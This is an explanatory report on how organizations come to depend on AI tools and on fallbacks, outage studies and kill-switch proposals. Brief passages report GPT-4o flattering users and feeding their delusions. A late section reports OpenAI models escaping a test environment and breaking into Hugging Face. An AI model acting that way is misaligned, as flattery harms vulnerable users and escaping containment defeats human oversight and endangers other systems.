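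One of AccComp's services was tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. The country's tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss, called depreciation, differently. Accountants have to record the difference every year, and errors that build up are hard to trace later. In 2008 the firm bought specialized software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports.

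The software worked extremely well. It kept up with changes in the law, rarely made an error, and could explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom asked it to. They stopped checking reports they were legally responsible for, and when the tax office had questions, one of them pasted in the answers the software suggested. As a precaution, AccComp made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. But nobody tested what they had learned, and one accountant recalled not paying attention during the sessions because the software already took care of everything.

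In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to put all the firm's accounting on one system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realize how much the accountants relied on the old software. The key user was unhappy with the decision and soon left, and the remaining accountants went back to spreadsheets. A few months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants had not known that the old software recorded them. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the errors and corrected the reports.

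To recover their skills, the accountants worked backward from old client files, read the law and the software's manual, and attended workshops, which were now compulsory. In November 2016, three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling to do the work without the old software. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

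The study covers only one firm, and the researchers relied on what people remembered instead of testing their skills. The software followed fixed rules, so it was more predictable than a language model. It is also unclear how much anyone forgot. Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the difficult parts of the work, so they seem more like the Turkish students than the Polish doctors. While the software was running, the firm could not tell people who had forgotten the skills from people who had never learned them, because their work looked equally good.

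The case still shows how an ordinary, competent firm can lose an ability without noticing. The software never broke down, so the managers had no outage to alert them. Their precaution depended on a single employee, who could resign. The vendor's own staff rescued the firm, but they would not have been available if the vendor had gone bankrupt.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has much longer experience with automation than office work does. Airline pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes of most flights, and a long-haul pilot may land just a few times a month. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

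Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Most office work that AI takes over is closer to these mental tasks than to steering. The planners may therefore have trouble deciding which pile a difficult letter belongs in, even though they will still know how to put letters in piles.

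Practice helps only with the situations people have practiced. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had plenty of experience with takeoffs and landings, but French investigators found that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. If an insurer has its staff read one simple report without AI every month, they may be equally unprepared for difficult ones.

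### How quickly skill is lost and recovered

The Polish study suggests that some loss can appear within three months, if the effect is real. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) gives a broader estimate by combining the results of 53 articles. People lost almost no skill immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice their average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer down to about the bottom 8% of the original group. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones. Many of the experiments tested people who had only recently learned a task, so people with years of experience may well retain more.

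An organization can lose its skills even if none of its employees forgets anything. Suppose 15% of the planners leave every year, and their replacements never learn to sort letters by hand. After four years, only about half of the planners have ever done it. After seven years, which is how long AccComp had its software, about a third have. Recovery also gets harder, because fewer people are left to teach the others.

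How quickly people recover seems to depend on how much of the job they gave up. The Norwegian doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, and AI helped with only one part of the work. Within a few months, any loss of skill had become too small for the researchers to detect. AccComp's accountants had handed over an entire process and needed many months of study and outside help. People can usually relearn a task they once knew well faster than a beginner can learn it, but the firm's newer accountants did not have that advantage.

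### When a lost skill does not matter

Most people cannot start a fire without matches or do long division quickly, and they manage well. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing an obsolete skill is harmless, and that keeping it up takes time people could spend learning something more useful. If an AI tool is always available and better than the people it replaces, paying them to stay in practice looks like a waste.

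This argument is good when both conditions hold. Calculators are a fair example, since they are nearly always right and anyone can buy another for a few dollars. AI services were recently unavailable around half a percent of the time, and AccComp's experience shows that even a very reliable tool can disappear because a manager wants a simpler computer system. It is also not enough for a tool to be better on average if a person still has to catch its mistakes. AccComp's accountants remained legally responsible for their clients' reports whether or not they understood them.

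A reasonable test of whether to keep a skill is to compare how long people would take to relearn it with how long the organization can wait. If planners can relearn their sorting work in three days and their department can tolerate five days of downtime, the department can let the skill go. If relearning how to prepare a tax return takes a year and the return is due in a month, someone has to stay in practice, unless the firm can reliably hire a person who already has the skill. By this test, many skills are not worth keeping, and an organization can concentrate on the few that are.

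### Practicing without AI

Keeping a skill need not take much time. If every planner sorts letters by hand for half a day each month, this takes about 2.5% of their working time. US rules similarly require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. New staff need more practice because they have to learn the work first.

Both letters about the Polish study recommend periods of work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure how well doctors perform with and without AI, and to report the two results separately. A hospital that looks only at the combined result could miss a decline in unaided skill, as AccComp did.

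But switching off a useful tool can harm the people it serves. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little from an occasional examination without AI. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients out of every 100 when they had AI. If the AI was responsible for all of that difference, 100 practice examinations without it would leave about eight patients with a polyp that the doctor would have found with AI. Practicing on a simulator or on old cases avoids this problem. For example, an insurer could have its staff summarize twenty past medical reports by hand every month and check their summaries against the known answers, without delaying or misjudging any current claims.

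No good trial seems to have tested how much practice preserves a skill that people otherwise leave to AI. The advice rests mainly on experience in aviation and general research about memory. Organizations may also struggle to make people practice. In an early version of the Anthropic experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers got reliable results only after moving to another recruitment platform, where they could watch recordings of the participants' screens.

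## What happens when an organization loses its AI tool?

The most direct test of dependence is to take the tool away and see what work stops. Few managers would agree to this for long, but an outage or a ban has much the same effect, and researchers can then compare people who lost the tool with similar people who kept it. Economists call this a natural experiment because an event outside the participants' control determines who loses access and when.

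Suppose programmers in one country publish 100 updates a day before a ban and 90 after it, while programmers in a neighboring country without a ban go from 100 to 97. The neighbor's drop might come from something that affected both countries, such as a holiday, so the best estimate is that the ban reduced output by seven updates a day rather than ten. This method is called difference-in-differences.

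Most outages last only a few hours, and people can put off a lot of work for that long. A study of outages may therefore miss the effects of an outage that lasted a week. People may also switch to another AI tool, in which case the study measures the loss of one product rather than the loss of AI.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors were trading with its help. SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies that had just released news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), which makes sense if traders were using ChatGPT to digest the news. Xiaoxue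 He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a similar drop of 5.6% in trading by individual investors.

These averages include people who never used ChatGPT. A 6% drop overall would mean that its users traded 30% less if they accounted for a fifth of all trading, but only 10% less if they accounted for three-fifths. The drop is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they depended on it, because many of them could trade later.

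### Programmers during Italy's ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Researchers have since used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure how the ban affected programmers' work, and they reached very different answers.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of some software fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. But releases were already rare, at about 2.4% of user-days, and broader measures of output did not change significantly.

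The same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users and the first four working days without ChatGPT. This time, they found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, although these programmers did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two of those days. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners had trouble spotting them.

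Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, having ChatGPT increased output most for less experienced programmers, the opposite of what the four-day study suggests.

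A four-week window is better for studying dependence because people can't postpone everything for a month, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect one country and not another. A fall of about 6% seems plausible, but the evidence is not strong because the results change so much with the window and the measure.

These findings probably understate the effect of losing all AI tools, even at that time. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and many could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few organizations had reorganized their work around it.

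The ban also affected office work outside programming. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

### Outages of newer coding tools

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied more recent outages using automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum's records show when someone installs a new trading program and every trade that existing programs make, so Wu could separate the work of building software from the work the finished software does.

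Wu estimated what happens when OpenAI's or Anthropic's services for programmers are disrupted for eight hours.

| Day | New trading programs: traders releasing one, compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

The second dip probably reflects programs that were still at an early stage when the outage began. The apparent rebound on the third day suggests that traders postponed some releases rather than canceling them. Over all four days, the number of traders making releases was about 15% below normal, though the true shortfall could be anywhere from almost zero to 31%.

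Outages had little effect on programs that traders had already installed. During outages across all the AI companies Wu tracked, the most common type of automated trade continued at 99% of its normal rate. Similarly, if an insurer used AI to write an ordinary program that searches medical reports, the program would keep running during an outage.

Eight hours is also longer than the average disruption Wu counted at OpenAI and Anthropic, which lasted 3.6 hours. Under Wu's model, a 3.6-hour outage would reduce that day's releases by about a sixth.

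The blockchain does not show which traders use AI, so Wu inferred AI use from the timing. Contracts unrelated to trading make a useful comparison, and the number of traders creating any kind of lasting contract hardly changed. However, forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which trading programs also carry out, were well below normal during outages, and Wu could not determine why. Overload also caused 19% of the outages with a stated cause, so outages are not entirely random.

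In the study, traders created about a third fewer new trading programs during OpenAI's outages, even though competing AI services were often available. The drop should have been smaller if most of them had a second vendor ready, which hints that many did not.

### Work that people postpone or refuse

Diaries can show what people do while a tool is missing, which records of finished work do not. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over. Others dropped tasks or accepted a lower standard, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. One worked overtime. Some who had been reluctant to ask colleagues for help did so and found it more useful than AI.

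Six of the ten were students, and all of them knew when they would get their tools back. An insurer facing a sixty-day wait could not postpone its claims in the same way. The diaries do show why an outage may look less harmful than it is, because a count of completed tasks would not reveal a drop in the quality of the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, met stronger resistance when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers (METR, 2026). In its trials, experienced programmers list tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the 47 newcomers were about 4% faster, but both results were also consistent with AI having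 no effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because so many people avoided working without AI. Some refused to join, though METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

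Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds those 30 tasks from a trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10%. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

The missing tasks matter even more for measuring dependence, because they are the ones most likely to stop in an outage. Still, being unwilling to work without a tool is different from being unable to. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The programmer could do this work without AI, but an employer that lost AI for a month would get much less of it done.

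### How much output would disappear?

Heavy use can also make dependence look worse than it is. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub programmers, found that successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same programmers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

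If losing AI simply reversed these gains, coding activity would fall by 64%, but releases by only 23%. Customers might notice even less, since Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

However, losing an AI tool may not simply reverse the gain from adopting it. The researchers attribute the gap to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing code, and estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. This limits how much a firm gains from more AI, because its reviewers become the bottleneck. It could also make the loss larger than 23% if a firm has kept its reviewers but has nobody left who can write code, because they would soon have no new code to review.

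Losing an AI tool can also do less harm than expected if people have learned from it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. It had suggested replies that workers could read and remember. A tool like this seems more likely to teach a skill than one that takes over the whole task.

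### Hospitals without their computers

Studies of AI outages measure lost output but not serious harm. The best evidence that losing a tool can be deadly comes from hospitals hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays the attacker. A hospital's electronic records seldom injure anyone by themselves, but staff use them to check allergies, order scans and give the right drugs.

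In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, to compare these hospitals with others in the same state, excluding those close enough to receive the attacked hospitals' patients.

In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of care, and recovered within three weeks. Staffing did not change noticeably, so output per worker fell. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, probably because doctors can write notes on paper but need computers for CT scans.

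The researchers' main estimate of deaths covers patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the hospital could not have chosen them in response to it. Their risk of dying there rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.07). When the researchers used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. The published version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives 34% to 38%. SecureWorld (2024) summarizes the finding as a rise from about three deaths per 100 hospitalized Medicare patients in normal times to four during an attack.

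The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who would have died soon after leaving may have died in the hospital instead, or the data may have been too noisy to show a longer-term effect. But deaths in the hospital rose by 36% to 55% in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, which suggests the harm was real.

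The harm to patients was much larger than one would guess from the hospitals' own losses. The researchers roughly calculated that an average hospital lost $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total. A hospital that considered only this loss would spend too little on its fallback.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere and had no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. Taking in those patients would be much harder if every hospital in a region lost the same system at once. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* notes that a disruption of the same size may do more harm in rural areas, where the next hospital is farther away.

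Ransomware attacks are an imperfect guide to what happens when a hospital loses an AI tool, because they can disable records, imaging and drug dispensing at the same time. If a hospital loses only an AI note-taking tool, staff can go back to typing their notes. The comparison becomes closer as hospitals put AI into more of the systems that staff need to treat patients.

### When someone decides to take the tool away

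A vendor can withdraw a tool that works perfectly. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of consumer chatbots that people use as friends or partners, reports 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company's decision disrupted users' existing relationships with a chatbot.

In June 2025, the coding-tool company Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf had to find capacity through other companies that hosted the models. Two months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained.

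The harm from such a decision depends largely on whether the customer has enough notice to replace the tool. If the insurer needs sixty working days to hire and train readers, and its vendor gives sixty calendar days' notice, or about forty-three working days, the insurer will be about seventeen working days short. If the vendor is only retiring one version of a model, the insurer may need a week or two to test the next one.

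A good fallback can save an organization money even if its AI tool never fails, because the vendor may raise the price. Suppose suddenly losing its AI assistant would cost an insurer $5 million. If the vendor demands an extra $1 million a year starting tomorrow, the insurer will probably pay, at least for now. With six months' notice, it could set up a competing product while the old one was still running, and the vendor would have much less power to raise the price.

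Governments can also order organizations to stop using a tool. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but Trump gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months.

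Within days, the State Department switched its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was almost a year old. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services also began to drop Claude. In late March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order.

The deadlines roughly indicate how dependent officials thought the agencies were. A general office chatbot is easy to replace, even if the replacement is worse, while a model built into military systems is not. None of the agencies seems to have published an estimate of how much work it lost, so the quick switches show only that a substitute was available.

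### Comparing fallbacks

An organization that loses an AI tool can switch to another vendor, a local model or simpler software, have people do the work, or stop offering the service for a while.

| Fallback | Cost of keeping it ready | Time to start | Capacity | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor | A second contract and regular testing | Minutes if already connected, otherwise weeks | Often all the work | A shared supplier, or a rush of other customers |
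| Local open-weight model | Computers and someone to maintain them | Minutes to hours | Limited by the computers and the model's quality | A local power failure, or neglected setup |
| Simpler software | Keeping old rules up to date | Minutes to hours | Routine cases | Unusual cases, or rules that nobody has updated |
| Manual work | Wages and practice time | Immediately if staff are in practice | Limited by the number of trained people | Lost skills, resignations or missing records |
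| Suspending the service | Almost nothing | Immediately | None | Legal deadlines and urgent needs |

The length of the delay depends on how soon a fallback starts and how many claims it can handle a day. With no fallback, a five-day outage causes the insurer 13,750 claim-days of delay. A second vendor that takes a day to start but then handles 100 claims a day reduces this to 950. A local model that starts immediately but handles only 60 a day reduces it to 2,500, as would trained staff working at that pace.

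People are the most expensive fallback for a large volume of work. If the insurer's twelve former readers could together handle 100 claims a day, keeping two of them would cover about 17 a day, and the total delay would still be about 9,700 claim-days. But if only 15 claims a day are urgent, the two readers could handle them on time, and the insurer could let the rest wait or send them to a slower local model.

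Different losses require different fallbacks. A second vendor helps when a government bans one company's products, but may not help when both vendors fail together, as several did on September 3, 2026. A local model would keep working through most vendor outages, but not under a ban on all generative AI, when an organization could fall back on simpler software or trained staff. Many offices can wait out an outage of an hour or two.

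### Has anyone tested them?

No public survey seems to have asked a broad sample of firms whether they have tested working without AI. Asking only whether they have a plan would not be enough. US hospitals must keep contingency plans for losing their electronic records, yet during a 2022 cyberattack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they could not cope with the number of patients.

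A useful test would have to last longer than an afternoon, because people can postpone work. In Wu's data, releases were still below normal two days after an outage. The test should also include tasks that staff would rather avoid. METR's experience suggests that managers should pick the tasks at random instead of asking for volunteers.

Testing the loss of the assistant on a small part of the organization limits the delay. If the insurer switches off the assistant for one day and processes no claims, the delay totals 550 claim-days. If it withholds the assistant from a tenth of its claims for five days, the worst case is 50 unfinished claims. Clearing them at ten a day would bring the total delay to 250 claim-days, and the insurer would learn what happens after the first day. Managers should tell staff in advance which urgent claims they can move back to the assistant, and check the quality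 of the finished work as well as the number of claims.

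## Can dependence make an AI failure catastrophic?

The insurer that loses its assistant can eventually get back to work by hiring and training new readers. A catastrophe requires either much greater harm in the meantime or a loss that nobody can reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse that rules out rebuilding a viable civilization, and the loss of human influence over the future. It distinguishes these from a civilization-scale disaster, from which people may recover.

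Dependence on AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. A failure could spread through services that people need to live, officials could leave a dangerous model running because too many organizations rely on it, or institutions could gradually stop needing people. Each requires a chain of events, some much less plausible than others.

### Failures across essential services

Suppose a power company, a phone network, a bank and a hospital all schedule their work with the same AI model. If the model fails, all four lose their schedules at once. This is a common-mode failure, and repairing the model would help all four.

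Now suppose that only the power company uses the model, and its failure causes a blackout. A few hours later, the batteries at the phone masts run out, the bank stops processing payments, and the hospital runs on a generator. This is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a shared fault and a cascade can happen together, but that simultaneous failures do not by themselves show a cascade. The two also need different defenses. Using a different model would protect the phone network from the shared fault, but the network would need bigger batteries to survive the blackout.

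A cascade becomes a catastrophe only if an AI failure stops an essential service, the fallbacks fail to contain the disruption, and the damage hinders repairs. The disruption must then last until people run out of necessities such as clean water and medicine.

Ordinary software has already contributed to the early steps. On August 14, 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without the operators noticing. Several power lines then failed after touching trees, and about two hours after the alarms stopped, a blackout spread to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm program could not damage a power line, but the operators relied on it to learn of problems.

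Damage can also hinder repairs. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. The grid's managers later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that could have lasted weeks or longer.

In a simple model, the size of a cascade depends heavily on how many services have working fallbacks. Suppose each failed service would disable 1.8 others, on average, if none had a fallback. If working fallbacks protect three-quarters of services, each failure disables only 0.45 others on average, and one initial failure leads to about 1.8 failures in total, including the first. If fallbacks protect half, each failure disables 0.9 others and the expected total is ten. If they protect fewer than about 44%, each failure disables more than one other on average,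 and the cascade can keep growing until few services are left to disable.

Real services are not connected this evenly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some theoretical networks are more fragile when they depend on each other. They add that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its connections and protections. They also warn that safeguards that look separate may rely on the same communications or suppliers. For example, a hospital's generator is less useful if the fuel company takes orders through the AI system that failed.

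The weakest step is from a widespread failure to a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that widespread disruption does not establish a permanent outcome, because someone also has to explain why people could not survive and rebuild. Even a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery was impossible. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome once it happens, the probability of a permanent outcome through that catastrophe is

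*p*(1 − *Q*)

If there were a 1% chance of a catastrophic cascade this century and a 99.9% chance that people would recover from it, the chance of a permanent loss would be 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either probability. A cascade could still kill a great many people even if the country recovered.

### Reasons to expect recovery

Societies have a good record of recovering from large blackouts. After the 2003 North American blackout, most people had electricity again within two days, although some parts of the United States waited four. In April 2025 a blackout hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and most customers had power by the next morning.

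These cases are good evidence about failures that leave the equipment intact and the neighbors unharmed. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which it could not have done if the same fault had also stopped their grids. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point that surviving historical disasters does not guarantee that people will survive the next one.

Vendors also have a reason to prevent failures, since a service that many organizations depend on brings in a lot of revenue. But a vendor does not bear most of the cost of an outage. If an outage would cost customers $1 billion and the vendor $50 million in refunds and canceled contracts, the vendor has a financial reason to spend no more than $50 million to prevent it. If customers cannot easily leave, the vendor loses even less, so dependence can also weaken its incentive to prevent failures.

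AI may help with recovery too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it can help infrastructure operators detect and respond to problems. A model that worked out the safest order for restarting power stations might shorten a blackout considerably. It would have to run on a computer with its own power supply, though, because a model in a distant data center could be unreachable when operators needed it.

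### When withdrawing an unsafe model costs too much

Dependence on a model can give regulators reason to tolerate more harm from it, even if it never has an outage. Suppose hospitals across a country use one model to decide which patients to see first, and researchers find a flaw in it that kills two patients a day. If the hospitals have no other way to sort patients, switching the model off would cause delays that kill ten a day, so a regulator trying to save lives would leave it running. If they have kept enough trained nurses to prevent nine of those ten deaths, the regulator should switch it off, even though the flaw is just as deadly.

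The choice is harder when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose the flaw instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of killing 50,000 people. That is an expected five deaths a day, fewer than the ten a day from switching the model off. If hospitals need sixty days to prepare a fallback, a regulator who compares only these averages would leave the model on and accept about a 0.6% chance of the disaster in that time.

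This becomes a route to catastrophe if four things happen:

1. Organizations give up their alternatives to a model.
2. Somebody discovers a serious flaw only after they have done so.
3. Officials or the vendor keep the model in use because withdrawing it would do immediate harm.
4. The flaw causes a catastrophe before a replacement is ready.

#### Heparin in 2008

Medicine has a well-documented example of the third step. Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals need it for dialysis and heart surgery. In early 2008, the companies Baxter and APP each supplied about half of the heparin used in the United States. That January, health officials learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions, and soon connected the reactions to Baxter's heparin. Baxter recalled nine batches, but reports of reactions kept coming.

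The fullest account is *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Baxter told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, that it wanted to recall almost all its heparin. On February 8, the FDA worked with Baxter to postpone the recall until APP could supply nearly the whole country.

On February 11, the FDA (2008) told reporters that a recall would cause an "immediate and severe shortage". It had received about 350 reports of bad reactions and did not know their cause. It advised doctors to use the lowest dose they could, give it slowly and have resuscitation equipment ready.

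The wider recall came on February 28, when FDA (2008) announced that APP could now meet the country's needs. By then there were 448 reports involving any brand of heparin, 389 of which named Baxter's. GAO dates the recall a day later. It also says FDA postponed a recall that Baxter wanted, while Baxter (2008) said that it and FDA had concluded together that the recall should wait. Both give fear of a shortage as the reason for the delay.

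Nobody knows whether the twenty-day delay increased or reduced deaths. The FDA later reviewed 94 reports of deaths and judged that heparin had probably caused three. It could not tell whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin, because the reports did not include batch numbers. There is also no count of the patients who would have died in a shortage.

The fallback was less independent than it looked, because both companies got most of their raw heparin from China. Foreign regulators had linked APP's main supplier to contamination in their own countries. The FDA concluded that the heparin APP distributed in the United States was clean. If that heparin had been contaminated too, the country would have had no large safe supply to switch to.

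#### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's removal and quick restoration of GPT-4o is a weaker example. On August 4, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that the model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later, the company removed it from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users protested, and the next day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back. All paying users had it again by August 12, according to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025).

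OpenAI may have withdrawn GPT-4o for reasons other than safety, so the episode does not clearly show users forcing the company to restore a model it considered dangerous. OpenAI removed several other models on the same day, and Willison notes that one goal of the new GPT-5 was to spare users from choosing among models. Businesses that connected their own software to GPT-4o never lost access to it. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima says the removal came as the media were reporting on users' delusions, but does not show that those reports caused it.

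The evidence of a safety motive is stronger for the final withdrawal from ChatGPT, on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) publicly explained that it had improved its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. In late October, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said that the model was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI continued to offer it for more than three months after that.

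The episode shows that users' attachment to a model can get its withdrawal reversed within a day. It is weaker evidence about organizational dependence, because many of the protesters were individuals who valued the model's companionship or its help with creative work.

An earlier problem with GPT-4o had a quicker remedy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to undo the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users could go back to an earlier version, so nobody lost the service. But the Journal reports that the earlier version was still too flattering, so a replacement that is easy to switch to may share some of the same faults.

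Withdrawing a model from one product may not end its use either. GPT-4o remained available to software developers after February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were making their own substitutes.

Neither case reached the fourth step, which is the weakest part of this route. Heparin had a replacement within three weeks, and doctors could reduce the danger in the meantime. The reported harms from GPT-4o were serious, but they happened to individuals over many months. A catastrophe would require a flaw that could do enormous harm before anyone could limit it, and an obvious danger on that scale would give officials a strong reason to accept a shortage. The danger is greatest when officials are unsure about the flaw but can clearly see the harm that withdrawal would cause.

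### The power to switch a model off

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an emergency power of this kind in the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

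Descriptions of the bill differ on when officials could use this power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models the government considers too dangerous, while TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) refers to orders after catastrophic incidents. If officials could use the power only after an incident, it would not help with a danger they discover in advance.

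TechRepublic also raises the problem of continuity for businesses that use the models. By ordering a shutdown, the government would deliberately cause a common-mode failure, cutting off every customer at once. Officials would have to weigh the model's danger against stopped insurance claims, delayed hospital appointments and other disruptions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an organization with the legal authority and technical ability to stop a system can still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

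The Defense Department had six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, but officials could not allow that long in an emergency. The threat of a shutdown may also do less to make developers careful if they expect officials to hesitate.

Slowing a model down could help. Suppose the government orders a vendor to cut its service by 80% and keep the rest for hospitals and other urgent users. If a flaw in the model does harm each time somebody uses it, this would prevent much of the harm while keeping the most important work going. It would help less if the model were breaking into other computers, since even a slowed model might do that. The vendor would also need to know which customers had urgent needs, which is difficult when customers buy the model through other software companies.

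Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can monitor and stop their AI agents will win customers from those who cannot. This is plausible for customers who want to stop their own agents when they misbehave. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider such controls in their contracts before a law requires them. Customers may be less enthusiastic about a shutdown switch that the government controls.

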